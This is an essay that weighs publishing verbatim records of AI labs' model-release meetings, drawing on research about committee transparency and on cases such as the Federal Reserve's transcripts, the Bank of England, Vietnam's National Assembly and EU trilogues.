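Prat shows that this happens only if, roughly, one of the two opinions is a much stronger sign of talent than the other. Otherwise, publishing the choice does no harm and helps the employer tell good experts from bad. But the employer gains most from looking at the choice afterwards in the same cases where she should have promised not to look. So people need to know about any secrecy, and believe in it, before they speak.

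Prat advises against revealing a decision before its consequences are visible. Sweden, which has the oldest freedom of information law, releases the working papers behind a public decision only once officials have carried it out. The US Supreme Court made a similar argument in 1974, during the Watergate affair, writing that people who expect publicity "may well temper candor with a concern for appearances". A lab following this advice would publish its records after a specified event, such as a year of public use without serious harm, instead of after a fixed period. This again fails for an AI model that is never released, because no event would trigger publication of the meeting that stopped it.

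### Committees that close ranks

Prat's expert works alone, but on a committee each member's reputation also depends on whether the others agree with her. *On Committees of Experts* (Visser and Swank 2005, published in a journal in 2007) starts from the observation that competent people looking at the same question should reach the same answer. An outsider who hears that a committee was split can therefore infer that somebody on it was wrong, so both sides gain from hiding the split once they have decided. The paper quotes a former vice-chairman of the Federal Reserve who thought members should "argue in the Board meetings but close ranks in public".

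The same concern for reputation can distort the decision even when the meeting is closed. Suppose that a project should go ahead only if every member privately thinks it is good. If it goes ahead, the public can infer that the members all agreed. If it doesn't, they might have disagreed. Members who care enough about their reputations will therefore approve projects that they ought to reject. In a lab that launched only when its reviewers were unanimous, the reviewers would look competent if they approved a launch and divided if they delayed it. A closed meeting is therefore not a neutral baseline for judging an open one.

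Visser and Swank's historical example is the Kennedy administration's approval of the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, as described by the psychologist Irving Janis. Several advisers had serious doubts but either kept them to themselves or let the plan's promoters at the CIA brush them aside. The historian Arthur Schlesinger hesitated to object because he feared seeming presumptuous to the others at the table, even though there was no public transcript of the meetings.

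*How committees of experts interact with the outside world* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2007) examines what happens when the public gets tired of united fronts and insists on hearing the discussion. In the paper's theory, an open meeting at first encourages honesty, as its supporters hope. Agreement looks good, and a member's honest view is more likely than not to match her colleagues' views, so she does best by stating it. But some meetings will still expose disagreement, which all the members would prefer to avoid. They therefore hold a pre-meeting, where they speak their minds and reach a sensible decision, and then support it unanimously in the recorded meeting. The public gets a transcript but is no better able to hold anyone accountable. The paper specifically names verbatim transcripts as a measure that would lead to this outcome.

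This is the formal version of the hardest objection to a Hansard for labs. The members still decide well because they talk honestly in private, but accountability suffers. The argument also rests on the assumption that pre-meetings have no drawbacks, whereas real ones take time, leave traces in calendars and chat logs, and give a disgruntled participant something to leak. How far those drawbacks would deter people depends on the particular rules and workplace.

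*Decision making in committees* (Levy, 2007) examines votes rather than words and is somewhat more favourable to openness. It finds that when votes are secret, members go along with whatever bias the committee's rules already have. If a reform needs a large majority, members vote against it more often than the rule alone would lead them to. Publishing the votes removes this effect, and the committee accepts more reforms. In an AI lab that required a large majority to stop a launch, publishing votes should therefore make stops more frequent. Levy also finds that a secret procedure can still produce better decisions if the committee pairs it with the right voting rule.

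### Students, coloured balls and an audience

Theories like these are hard to test on real committees because outsiders can't see what each member privately knew. Fehrler and Hughes (2016; journal version 2018) therefore built an artificial committee in a Zurich laboratory for their paper *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*.

In one experiment, 132 students played 20 rounds in groups of three, with two members forming a committee and the third observing. A coin toss picked a blue jar or a red one, and the committee had to decide which it was. Each committee member had a one in four chance of being "well-informed" and receiving a ball of the jar's true colour. Other members drew a ball from the jar itself, which matched the jar's colour only 55% of the time. The two members stated their colours in a straw poll, chatted by text for 90 seconds and voted. The group chose red only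 if both voted for it, so blue was the default.

The observer then learned the true colour and estimated how likely each member was to have been well-informed. The members' pay depended entirely on that estimate, so they had only career concerns and earned nothing directly for getting the jar right.

Fehrler and Hughes varied what the observer could see. The figures below are the share of committees that chose the wrong jar.

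| What the observer saw | Blue jar (the default) | Red jar | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group's decision only | 28.3% | 25.8% | 27.0% |
| The decision and each member's vote | 15.5% | 46.1% | 30.8% |
| The decision, the votes and every message | 15.8% | 50.7% | 33.3% |

Full publication roughly doubled the errors when the default was wrong and nearly halved them when it was right. These differences within each colour have much stronger statistical support than the overall gap, 27% against 33%, where each figure has a standard error of about three points.

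This is partly because members were less willing to admit ignorance when the observer could read their chat. When the observer saw only the decision, 91.5% of members told their partner how well-informed they were, and hardly any of them lied. When the observer could read the chat, only half did. Of those, 80% claimed to be well-informed, and just over half of these claims were false.

Members also became stubborn. A well-informed person has no reason to change her mind, so anyone who states one colour and votes for the other reveals that she was unsure. When only the decision was visible, every poorly informed member whose partner claimed to know better and named the other colour switched to that colour, but fewer than half did when everything was visible. Observers did punish switching, rating members who stated the wrong colour but then voted for the right one about 20 points lower, out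 of 100, than those who had been right throughout. This is worrying for a safety meeting, where people talk so that somebody might learn something and change position.

Stubborn members rarely reach unanimity, and a divided committee falls back on its default. The effect of publication on safety would therefore depend on what a lab does when its reviewers disagree. If the lab holds an AI model back until every reviewer is satisfied, publishing their arguments would lead to fewer dangerous launches and more needless delays. If the launch goes ahead unless the reviewers agree to stop it, publication would make the lab miss more real dangers. Fehrler and Hughes point out that this is roughly the opposite of what Levy's theory implies for published votes. Levy's theory assumes that members can't talk to one another before voting, unlike members of real committees.

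In the middle row of the table, which bears on the pre-meeting problem, members talked in private and only their votes became public. Fehrler and Hughes compare this to a committee that has moved its real discussion out of the recorded room. They had predicted that private talk would make these committees as accurate as the fully secret ones, but the committees did almost as badly as the fully public ones. Well-informed members caused much of the trouble. In the straw poll, 19% of them lied to their partner about the colour they had seen, apparently so that the partner would vote wrongly and they would stand out. Talking in private did not make members honest while they still competed for credit in public. A real pre-meeting might do better if it ended in a unanimous vote, because nobody could then stand out.

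### Members with something to gain

The students in Zurich had no stake in which jar it was, whereas lab employees who own shares have a stake in the launch. Mattozzi and Nakaguma (2022) added such interests in *Public versus Secret Voting in Committees* and found a case in their experiment where openness clearly helps.

They put 216 students at the University of Bologna into committees of three. Again the task was to pick the right colour. On average, half the members knew the answer for certain and half knew nothing, and anyone could abstain. A correct decision earned each member 10 points. Each member also had a favourite colour, which earned them an extra 1 point in some sessions and 14 in others if the committee chose it, whether or not it was correct. A member who personally voted for the correct colour also got a bonus, which stood in for reputation, of 1 point in the "secret" sessions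 and 9 in the "public" ones.

When members had a strong private interest, committees decided correctly 77.8% of the time under public voting and 66.5% under secret voting. The difference came largely from informed members whose knowledge went against their interest, 79% of whom voted for the truth under public voting, compared with 41% under secret voting.

With a weak interest, the two systems did about equally well over all rounds, at 84% and 85%. In the last five rounds, when players had more experience, secret voting did better, at 89% to 77%. The difference came from the uninformed members, who would have done best to abstain and let the others decide. Half of them abstained under secret voting, but only 22% did under public voting, because abstaining doesn't help a member's reputation.

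The result gives some support to publication if commercial pressure is the main danger in a release meeting. It favours secrecy if everyone in the room already wants the right answer but few of them know it. Labs presumably hold both kinds of meeting. The executives' final discussion might be closer to the first kind, and a technical review to the second.

The experiment represented "public voting" by a larger bonus for voting correctly. No student watched or rated another, and nobody published anything. The results therefore show how people respond to a reward for being right, but the experiment assumed that publicity creates such a reward. The members also voted without discussion, so the experiment did not test the effect of recording what people say.

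### When having to explain yourself helps

Psychologists have found that accountability sometimes improves thinking. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed many experiments to find out when it does and when it makes biases worse. Philip Tetlock later told Government Executive (2017) that for accountability to help, people must expect to answer to an audience they respect but whose views they don't know, and must be under no pressure to justify what they have already said or done. He called this "predecisional accountability to an unknown audience", and added that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement.

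Speakers who don't know what their audience believes can't take the easy course of agreeing with it, so they have to imagine several possible objections and prepare for each. This preparation is much of the discipline effect.

It also matters whether the audience judges how people reached a decision (process accountability) or how it turned out (outcome accountability). *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) surveyed the experiments comparing the two. People who expected to explain their process searched for information more thoroughly, gave probabilities that better matched the facts, and were less inclined to put more resources into a failing course of action. One suggested reason is that answering for results they can't control puts people under stress, which tends to make their thinking more rigid, while people who answer for their methods know that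 a defensible method will protect them.

Prat wants the audience to see results but not choices, while the psychologists would rather it judged methods than results. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the employer in Prat's model sees only the expert's choice, not the reasoning behind it, and uses that choice to guess at her talent. The audiences in the psychology experiments ask how participants reached their decisions. A verbatim transcript would contain both the choice and the reasoning, so readers could use it to guess at the speakers' talent or to judge how they decided.

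A published record of release meetings would meet Tetlock's conditions only in part. Speakers would know about the record before they made up their minds, as he requires. The eventual readers would include investors, regulators and safety campaigners who want opposite things, so no speaker could please them all, but she would know what the chief executive in the meeting wanted. Speakers would also respect some readers more than others. An engineer might respect a regulator's technical staff but not a rival's lawyers.

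The condition about past statements is the hardest to satisfy. A lab's record would hold its experts to their old opinions, as Hansard does with politicians. The record might improve the first meeting about an AI model but make the fifth one worse, because people would defend what they had said in the first four.

Patil and colleagues doubt whether the laboratory findings apply to organisations. In most of the experiments, participants didn't know what the evaluator would count as a good method, so they thought broadly to be safe. Employees usually know, so they can follow the approved procedure, whether or not it works, and do nothing more. An engineer who suspected that the standard tests were missing a danger could still say on the record that the model had passed them all, and no reader could fault her process.

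Judging results as well as methods may be part of the remedy. A 2017 study, *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, found that holding forecasters accountable for their methods made them better at sharing what they knew. Holding them accountable for results as well made their forecasts more accurate than accountability for methods alone. Unlike forecasts, release decisions often cannot be checked conclusively against later events.

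### From students to engineers

Much of this research leaves out the discipline effect by design. In Prat's theory and others of its type, people are given their evidence and cannot get more by working harder. The students in Zurich and Bologna received their information from the experimenter and could not have prepared better. An engineer who knows that strangers will read her words might run an extra test before a meeting. If publication has that effect, these experiments could not have detected it, so their results probably make publication look worse than it is.

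These studies also deal with opinions that nobody can check. A student in the laboratory could not show her partner the ball she had drawn, whereas an engineer can put a test log on the screen for colleagues to inspect. That makes bluffing harder and changing sides less embarrassing. Visser and Swank's results suggest that members would still have an incentive to present a united front, because in their theory that incentive persists even when members cannot misrepresent their evidence.

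Deep knowledge could also weaken the conformity effect, because people who have spent ten years on one problem usually have some idea how good they are. The expert in the worked illustration doesn't, so she has little reason to trust her own judgment over the crowd's. Prat reports that giving experts information about their own ability reduces the pressure to conform, but that the main results still hold.

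Conviction can also lead an expert to speak. The illustrative expert cares only about her reputation, and she gains about 0.21 by keeping quiet where the truth stays hidden. She would speak if preventing a bad launch were worth more to her than that, on the same scale. For many people who choose to work on AI safety, it would probably be worth much more. Even the students were more honest than the theory predicted. In Bologna, two-fifths of the informed members with a strong interest in the wrong answer voted in secret for the right one, against their financial interest.

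But conviction also creates problems, and the experiments provide little evidence about them. Someone who is sure that a technology is dangerous might use the transcript to address supporters outside the company instead of colleagues in the room. The stakes in the experiments were also much lower, since the Zurich students earned about 57 Swiss francs each, whereas an engineer might be risking a career.

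A 1999 experiment gives some reason to expect working professionals to conform too. In *Do the Right Thing*, staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. When held accountable, they sometimes emphasised whatever was acceptable to the people they felt they answered to, whereas the laboratory literature might have suggested that they would emphasise the most accurate information. For an engineer in a release meeting, those people might be the safety team, the chief executive or the public, and a transcript would give the public more weight.

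## Two real tests: the Federal Reserve's transcripts and Vietnam's National Assembly

No known case comes closer to a Hansard of expert decisions than the verbatim transcripts of the US central bank, the Federal Reserve (the Fed), which record working professionals with careers at risk. The Fed sets interest rates through its Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which meets eight times a year. Nineteen officials join the discussion: seven governors in Washington, including the chair, and the presidents of the twelve regional Reserve Banks. Only twelve of them can vote at any one time. Since late 1993, participants have expected that, after five years, the public will be able to read almost every word they say.

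### How the transcripts came out

Fed staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes. They then erased the tapes, as members believed, but first they typed up a nearly verbatim text and kept a copy in the archives. In 1993 Henry Gonzalez, who chaired the House Banking Committee, pressed the Fed to be more open because he was angry about its secrecy and about leaks to the markets. Most members learned about the archive during a conference call on 15 October that year, as Hansen, McMahon and Prat recount in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2017).

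Alan Greenspan, the chair, had told Gonzalez's committee that nobody would raise a half-formed idea if the public would soon hear of it. He feared the record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Under pressure, the Fed quickly agreed to publish the old transcripts with a five-year delay. By the November 1993 meeting, members already assumed that their words would be published, and in February 1995 the Fed formally extended the rule to future meetings.

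This gives researchers an unusually clean comparison. Until that October, nearly all the members thought no word-for-word record survived, so they had no reason to perform for one. The change surprised most of them, and it came from a politician rather than from members' unhappiness with how their meetings worked.

### Less dissent from the chair

Votes on the FOMC are usually unanimous or close to it, so they show little about who disagreed. Ellen Meade, a longtime Fed economist, therefore read the transcripts from 1989 to 1997 and recorded whether each member, when speaking, accepted Greenspan's proposal or wanted a higher or lower rate. She collected 1,205 opinions and found far more dissent in what members said than in how they voted.

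Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, used these data to test whether the prospect of publication had made members more reluctant to disagree. According to Hansen and colleagues' summary, members became less likely to voice dissent from the chair, an example of the conformity effect.

Part of the fall could instead come from members settling their differences with the chair before the meeting. Laurence Meyer, a former governor, recalled that Greenspan would visit each governor in the week before a meeting to explain his outlook and his "leaning". The FOMC tries to stay close to the federal law on open meetings, although it is not bound by it. That law forbids agencies to hold a private pre-meeting of the whole body, but one-to-one visits remain possible. Meyer joined the Fed after 1993, so we cannot tell from his account whether the transcripts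 made such visits more common.

### More numbers, fewer questions

Andrea Prat, whose theory of experts and transparency came up earlier, then worked with Hansen and another economist to analyze the whole conversation instead of the dissents alone. They studied the four years on either side of the change, following the nineteen people who were members when it happened. They analyzed the two main parts of each meeting separately. In the first, members described the economy after weeks of preparation, and Greenspan said little. In the second, he proposed a policy and the others reacted.

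Their simplest measures were counts of words, statements, questions and numbers. To measure content, they used a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. It sorted the committee's vocabulary into 40 topics, such as inflation or trade, and estimated how much attention each speaker gave to each one. The economists could then work out how many topics a member covered and how closely the member's mix of topics matched everyone else's. Using Meade's data as a guide, they also estimated how likely a member with that mix was to agree with Greenspan.

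On average, members talked for longer and quoted more figures after 1993. In the policy discussion, they also asked fewer questions and spoke less often, as if they were reading from scripts. The transcripts may not explain all of these changes. The Fed began lightly editing them after 1993, which may have removed some short interjections. The economy and the field of economics also changed, and an influential 1993 paper on setting interest rates may have made discussions more technical at every central bank.

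The economists therefore compared newcomers with veterans. Someone who has spent twenty years at the Fed has a settled reputation, while a newcomer still has one to make. If concern for reputation drives the change, newcomers should change more. An edit to the transcript or a recession, on the other hand, should affect everyone at the table in roughly the same way. The comparison rests on this equation:

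y = a + d + ηE + φ(T × E) + error

Here y is one measure of a member's talk at one meeting, such as how many numbers she quoted. Her usual habit is a, whatever affected everybody at that meeting is d, and her years of experience in the Fed are E. T is 0 before the change and 1 after it. The coefficient φ measures how much the response to the transcripts varied with each extra year of experience. For numbers in the economic discussion, φ was −0.21, so a newcomer's use of numbers rose by 20 × 0.21 = 4.2 per meeting more than that of a colleague with twenty more years of experience. That difference is roughly half the average before the change, which was about 8.3.

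| Measure | All members: economy | All members: policy | Newcomers compared with veterans: economy | Newcomers compared with veterans: policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | +10% | +30% | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Statements | No clear change | −16% | No clear difference | −34% |
| Questions | No clear change | −29% | No clear difference | −52% |
| Numbers quoted | +53% | +45% | +48% | +78% |

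The newcomers had apparently prepared more for the economic discussion, which looks like the discipline effect. They cited more figures, gave about 24% more of their attention to data, and raised subjects their colleagues did not. In the policy discussion, however, they spoke less often, kept to fewer topics, and chose topics closer to everyone else's. The estimated chance that they would go along with Greenspan rose by about 3.5%.

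Recording a lab's meetings could affect a junior engineer in a similar way. She might bring better charts but not ask the chief executive why the launch couldn't wait.

### Whether the committee gained or lost

To find out which effect was larger, Hansen and colleagues built a measure of influence that works like PageRank, Google's method of ranking web pages by which pages link to them. A member scores highly if other members, especially influential ones, later talk about the topics she raises. The measure covers both the later part of the same meeting and the next meeting.

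After 1993, newcomers' influence on the committee rose by 1% to 7% relative to veterans', depending on the version of the measure. Their influence on Greenspan rose by as much as 12%. The economists concluded that the extra preparation outweighed the lost candour, but they added that this did not prove monetary policy had improved.

This is the best evidence for a Hansard for experts, but it has serious weaknesses. The influence score measures shared subjects, not persuasion. A newcomer who correctly guesses what Greenspan will want to discuss next month gets a high score even if nobody listened to her. Conformity might also raise the score, because if the committee tends to return to the same topics, someone who sticks to them in one policy discussion will also match the topics of the next. The results within a single meeting are less open to this objection, because in the economic discussion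 newcomers had moved away from their colleagues' topics.

The economists also repeated their test with an imaginary change in October 1990. They found almost no statistically significant effects, which is reassuring. But they estimated a 47.5% rise in newcomers' use of numbers in the economic discussion, almost the same as for the real change. That estimate was too noisy to be statistically significant, but it makes this piece of evidence for discipline less convincing. The rise in the use of numbers during the policy discussion does not have this problem.

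The evidence for conformity is not solid either. When the economists used Meade's original record of dissents in their comparison of newcomers and veterans, they found no clear effect. Their own estimate of agreement with Greenspan was no longer statistically significant when they used 70 topics instead of 40.

Above all, comparing newcomers with veterans can reveal only a difference between them. If everyone on the FOMC had become equally guarded, the method would have attributed that to the meeting rather than to the transcripts. Greenspan could therefore have been right about the committee as a whole, and this test would not have detected it.

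### What readers can still find in the record

Members may have become more guarded, but the transcripts still contain much that the votes don't show. The University of Texas' *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025) describes "disagreement without dissent" on the FOMC. Members persistently hold different beliefs about the economy, for instance about how many jobs would be lost in bringing inflation down. The committee still presents a united front, largely because the chair has so much power over the decision.

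Hansen and colleagues found that during the housing boom of the 2000s, at least one member paid far more attention to financial markets than the typical member did. Anyone with the transcripts can look up who that was and what the others replied. But because the transcripts were released after five years, the public could read the warnings of 2005 only after the crash of 2008.

The transcripts have not ended open disagreement either. Kevin Warsh, who became the Fed's chair in May 2026, said he wanted "a good family fight", and members dissented at his second meeting, in July. *Early dissents versus Fed chief Warsh are the most since 1970* (Burns, 2026) counts formal votes, which the public sees long before any transcript, so these members were willing to oppose a new chair in public straight away.

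In other ways the Fed has become less open under Warsh. His first statement on interest rates was 132 words long, down from 341 in April (Rugaber, *Warsh's gamble*, 2026). By November he was also reducing the number of votes on rates, according to a New York Times report relayed in Raw Story's *Silence by Trump's Fed chief risks rattling markets* (2026). The five-year rule for transcripts appears to be unchanged. Robert Hetzel, a former Richmond Fed economist, wants the Fed to publish them sooner, along with the staff's forecasts, to make it more accountable (Koroes, *Ex-Richmond Fed official calls for greater FOMC transparency*, 2026).

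Warsh had already considered the use of transcripts in a 2014 study for the Bank of England. Hays reports in *Meade Wonders If Warsh's 2014 BOE Study Could Presage Changes* that Meade has wondered whether that work foreshadows what he will do at the Fed.

### The Bank of England records half the meeting

In March 2014 Andrew Tyrie, who chaired the House of Commons Treasury Committee, asked why the Bank of England did not publish transcripts as the Fed did. The Bank admitted that it taped the meetings of its Monetary Policy Committee, which sets British interest rates, and deleted the tapes once the minutes were published. It then asked Warsh, at that time a former Fed governor, to advise. LSE's *Warsh Review* (2014) traces both steps to Tyrie's questions.

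Warsh (2014), in *Transparency and the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee*, based his advice partly on listening to the tapes of the committee's two-day meetings. He was struck by how different the two days sounded. On the first day, members tested explanations of the data, interrupted one another and changed their minds. On the second, each explained how they would vote and why. Warsh connected this with management research by David Garvin and Michael Roberto, who distinguish inquiry, in which people look for the answer together, from advocacy, in which they defend an answer they already have. Garvin and Roberto found that inquiry tends to produce better decisions.

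Warsh therefore recommended that the Bank transcribe the second day and leave the first unrecorded. Publishing a transcript of the first day risked a "chilling effect" on the part of the meeting where members did their thinking. By the second day they had mostly made up their minds, so publication could do less harm. It would also hold each member to account for their own vote, and might keep them preparing properly in quiet times. To keep some public record of the first day, Warsh asked for fuller minutes that set out the competing explanations and how much weight members gave to each. He also asked for the staff's main briefing papers to be published with the transcripts.

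Warsh thought the delay should depend on the purpose. The public needs the decision and its reasons at once, but it takes years to see whether the decision was sound. After considering the length of business cycles and of members' terms, he suggested a lag of five to ten years, so that members would feel free to revise their views as new data came in. The Independent reported that the Bank chose eight years, with the first transcripts due in March 2023.

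Hansen and colleagues liked this design. They noted that members tend to read from prepared scripts on the second day, so the Bank loses little spontaneity by publishing what they say and may get better scripts. The scripts also limit what readers can learn. One theory discussed earlier predicts that a committee on the record will hold its real debate beforehand and perform the result. The Bank's policy is much like this, except that the earlier debate is official, has minutes, and includes the whole committee.

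A lab that copied the Bank would record the executives' final discussion but not the technical review. The public could read the named executives' own reasons, including those of any who opposed the launch, but not the argument about whether the tests were any good, which is probably what an outside expert would most want to read.

The Bank is also a difficult model for labs because Warsh advised against transcripts for its other two policy committees, which resemble a lab's safety committee more than the rate-setting committee does. One supervises individual banks, relies on their confidential data and decides by consensus. The other watches for rare disasters in the financial system. Warsh thought its field was too young for transcripts, although he suggested reconsidering after three to five years. He also pointed out that if its members do their job well, their worst fears will probably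 never come true. A committee that reviews AI models relies on confidential data, works in a young field and watches for rare disasters.

Yet Warsh could justify leaving those committees unrecorded because they answered to Parliament in other ways. For example, the head of the supervisory body appeared regularly before the Treasury Committee. Lab executives make no such regular appearances before a legislature, so his reasons for secrecy apply to labs better than his reassurance about accountability does.

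### An experiment on Vietnam's delegates

Central bankers who speak out may damage their reputations, but they have some protection from the people they contradict. Members of Vietnam's National Assembly have much less. Vietnam is a one-party state. Voters elect the delegates, but the party and state bodies that organise the elections influence who may stand and in which district.

Twice a year, the delegates spend two days questioning government ministers. Even a mild question can be awkward. One delegate asked what the information ministry was doing about phone companies that overcharged their customers. The minister didn't answer and, when asked again, had to admit that he had no information. About 70% of delegates don't take the risk and say nothing in these sessions.

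Malesky, Schuler and Tran (2012), in *The Adverse Effects of Sunshine*, tested what would happen if the public could easily follow individual delegates. The Assembly already published transcripts, but in files of 200 pages or more, which made it hard to find what any one delegate had said. The researchers worked with VietnamNet, a leading online newspaper, and chose 144 delegates at random to get personal pages on its website, with 318 others as a comparison group. They balanced the draw on traits that predict who speaks, such as how many questions a delegate had asked in the past.

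VietnamNet introduced the delegates to its readers between January and May 2010. It offered each of them an interview, but only 59 accepted. When the Assembly met, the newspaper hand-delivered a letter to tell the delegates that the public was watching. It then updated each delegate's page every day with what they had said and a scorecard, which included the number of questions they had asked that were critical of government policy.

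On average this changed nothing, as some delegates spoke more than before and about as many spoke less. But the effect varied with the share of people in a delegate's province who had internet subscriptions. When that share was about 8%, as in the country's two largest cities, delegates with pages asked significantly fewer questions. They also reduced their direct criticism of ministers by more than 12% compared with delegates without pages.

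The delegates with pages were 10% less likely to win another term in the 2011 election. The researchers found no sign that voters had turned against them, but the authorities had. They were less likely to renominate these delegates, or made them stand in districts that were harder to win.

Oddly, these delegates suffered even though they had not, on average, become more critical. Perhaps the authorities disliked the visibility itself. If so, an employee could suffer because of a published transcript even if she had said nothing that she wouldn't have said in private.

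The findings have limits. The fall in criticism comes from the provinces with the most internet subscriptions, and the average province had a subscription rate of about 1.4%. The comparison group had also won slightly more of the vote in 2007 (73.5% against 71%), so its members may have had safer seats to begin with. Malesky and colleagues report that their conclusions held after they adjusted for such differences, but they call the later findings more speculative. Anderson disputed the negative verdict in *Sunshine works*, a comment for the World Bank, and an average effect of zero leaves room for argument.

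A similar project in Uganda had a different result. Researchers published scorecards on randomly chosen members of parliament, and an early analysis found that these members were 50% more likely to take part in later sessions. Uganda's elections were flawed but competitive, so members could hope voters would reward hard work. Malesky and colleagues argue that publicity improves behaviour only when readers have some power over the speaker's job. In Vietnam the public could read the record, but the authorities decided what happened to the delegates.

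### What this means for people with an employer

| | Federal Reserve | Vietnam's National Assembly | A lab's release meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the speakers' jobs | The US president and Senate (governors); regional boards, with the governors' approval (bank presidents) | The authorities who organise nominations and districts | The company, often through someone in the room |
| Time to publication | Five years | About a day | Not settled |
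| Effect on criticism | Newcomers asked fewer questions | Fell where many people were online | Unknown |

A lab's staff are more like the Vietnamese delegates than the Federal Reserve governors. Readers of a transcript might admire an engineer who objected to a launch, but her employer would decide whether to renew her contract.

The Fed's record gives a hint that this kind of dependence matters. Hansen and colleagues' results became stronger when they left out every governor except the chair, so the regional presidents had apparently reacted more to the transcripts than the other governors had. A governor's full term is fourteen years, while a regional president has to seek reappointment every five and needs the governors' approval. Years before anyone knew about the transcripts, Lawrence Roos, once president of the St. Louis Fed, said that "a young, career-oriented President who's got a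 family to feed" tended to be more moderate in opposing the governors.

Roos's remark is a reminder that people hold back in front of their boss even without a record. Publication adds a second problem. As Malesky and colleagues see it, an authoritarian government can tolerate private criticism, and even benefit from it, because delegates warn it about trouble in their provinces. The same criticism becomes a threat when the public hears it. A chief executive might likewise welcome a blunt objection in a meeting but resent reading it in a newspaper a few days later. If staff expect that, a lab that publishes quickly could lose warnings it now gets privately.

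A longer lag before publication should weaken the motive to punish, since hardly anyone is embarrassed by an old objection to an old model. It is hard to say how much this would help, because the Fed and the Vietnamese Assembly differ in both the lag and the power over speakers, and neither experiment varied the lag alone. The Fed's five-year lag did not stop newcomers from changing how they spoke. Greenspan was chair for more than eighteen years, so many of their words were published while he was still in charge.

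A lab that had adopted the Fed's rule would now be publishing its meetings from late 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release. Old transcripts are more useful at the Fed because it makes the same sort of decision eight times a year. Readers can still learn from them how the committee thinks about inflation.

How soon a lab publishes remarks may therefore depend on who made them. A lab could publish what its most independent people say fairly soon, and wait longer to publish what is said by staff whom the chief executive can dismiss. At OpenAI, that would mean starting with the board's Safety and Security Committee.

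## Where negotiation goes when meetings are public: legislatures and open-meeting laws

Readers would learn little from a published record of OpenAI's safety committee discussions if the members had already settled the matter by phone. Negotiators need to make offers that they may later withdraw, and few people like doing that in front of an audience. This objection combines three claims: that negotiation has always been informal, that recording a meeting moves more of it elsewhere, and that the record is therefore worthless. Evidence from legislatures and open-meeting laws strongly supports the first claim and reasonably supports the second, though nobody seems to have measured how much negotiation moves. It doesn't support the claim that the record is worthless.

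### Deals before the debate at Westminster

Most Thursdays at about 12.30pm, the Leader of the House, a cabinet minister, tells the Commons what it will debate in the coming weeks. Hansard prints the announcement but not the bargaining behind it. The parties' managers, known as whips, meet regularly in private to negotiate the timetable, according to *Usual Channels*, a guide from the website Politics.co.uk. British politicians call these contacts "the usual channels". The whips and their officials talk daily, and civil servants such as the chief whip's private secretary play a large part. Until 2010 the whips also decided who would sit on and chair the Commons' select committees, which scrutinise government departments.

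It is hard to attribute these private negotiations to Hansard. Parties have to agree on a timetable, and they would be unlikely to do so in a chamber of 650 members even if no one were recording the debate.

Reformers have mostly tried to give the whips' decisions to bodies with a known membership rather than seek transcripts of the whips' conversations. The Hansard Society, which studies Parliament, contrasts Westminster with the devolved legislatures in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, where a business committee arranges the timetable. Bercow (2017), then Speaker of the Commons, proposed a similar committee for the House in *Opening up the Usual Channels*. The House had already gone part of the way by adopting changes recommended by the Wright committee, one of which let a committee of backbenchers schedule debates for roughly one day a week. A lecture published by the Parliament of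 Australia describes how these changes weakened the whips' patronage and their control of the agenda.

A lab where two executives make the real decisions on calls has the same choice. It could try to record the calls, or give the decision to a committee that outsiders can identify and question. OpenAI has partly done the second by giving its Safety and Security Committee the power to stop a release.

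### Open and closed debate compared

Parliament's select committees question witnesses in public and publish a transcript, like the one a member quoted against the prime minister in April 2026. They then meet in private, without Hansard's reporters, to agree on their report. Their formal minutes list the amendments that members pushed to a vote and how each member voted, but leave out the arguments.

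In continental Europe, more of the detailed lawmaking happens in committee. The constitutional law scholars Cristina Fasone and Nicola Lupo compared committees in the US House of Representatives, the Italian Chamber of Deputies and the European Parliament. They argued that as committees became more transparent, compromises tended to move to less formal places.

Whether the public loses by this depends partly on how secrecy changes debate. The political theorist Jon Elster compared two assemblies that wrote constitutions, the American convention of 1787, which met behind closed doors in Philadelphia, and the French assembly of 1789, which debated in front of noisy public galleries. Elster thought the Philadelphia delegates argued more seriously and changed their minds more easily, while the French speakers played to the crowd and found it hard to back down. But he also thought secrecy made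 it easier to bargain by threat. A speaker with an audience has to present a selfish demand as good for everyone, and may then have to moderate it to fit the argument. Elster called this the "civilizing force of hypocrisy".

These are only two cases, and one took place during a revolution. The Philadelphia convention also left a fairly full record, because James Madison, a delegate, took notes of the speeches. His notes came out in 1840, more than fifty years after the convention.

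Jürg Steiner, André Bächtiger and colleagues tried to measure the difference in their 2004 book *Deliberative Politics in Action*. They developed a discourse quality index, in which coders score each speech on, among other things, how fully the speaker justified a demand, whether the speaker appealed to the common good, and how respectfully the speaker treated other people's demands and counterarguments. They applied it to debates in Switzerland, Germany, Britain and the United States. Politicians treated one another with more respect in closed committees, but justified their demands more fully in public plenary sessions, where the whole chamber meets.

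The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of publicity, because a committee is also smaller than a plenary and meets before the parties have fixed their positions. Still, the result fits what the Bank of England's tapes suggested about its two-day meetings. An audience seems to encourage people to explain themselves and to discourage them from giving way. A lab's technical review needs people to give way when a colleague has better evidence, whereas outsiders judging the release mostly need the explanation.

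### How the European Union makes its laws

The EU's trilogues are the most important modern example of lawmakers bargaining in private. EU laws need the agreement of the European Parliament, which voters elect, and the Council, which consists of ministers from the member states. In trilogues, negotiators from the two institutions meet behind closed doors to work out a joint text, with help from the European Commission, the EU's executive. The EU treaties provide for up to three rounds of debate and voting, called readings, but don't mention trilogues.

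The Commission starts by publishing a proposal. A committee of Parliament debates and amends it in public, and the Council agrees its own position. Negotiators then hold a series of trilogues, which lasts seven to twelve months on average. Once they have a deal, Parliament and the Council vote on it, usually without substantial changes.

They have a good reason to leave the text alone. In a 2016 inquiry into trilogues, the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, explained that each side negotiates more willingly if it expects the other to pass the deal unchanged. So the decision has usually been made before the public vote. In the 2009 to 2014 parliamentary term, about 85% of EU laws passed at first reading, up from 29% two terms earlier. Negotiators held more than 1,500 trilogue meetings during that term, according to the Ombudsman.

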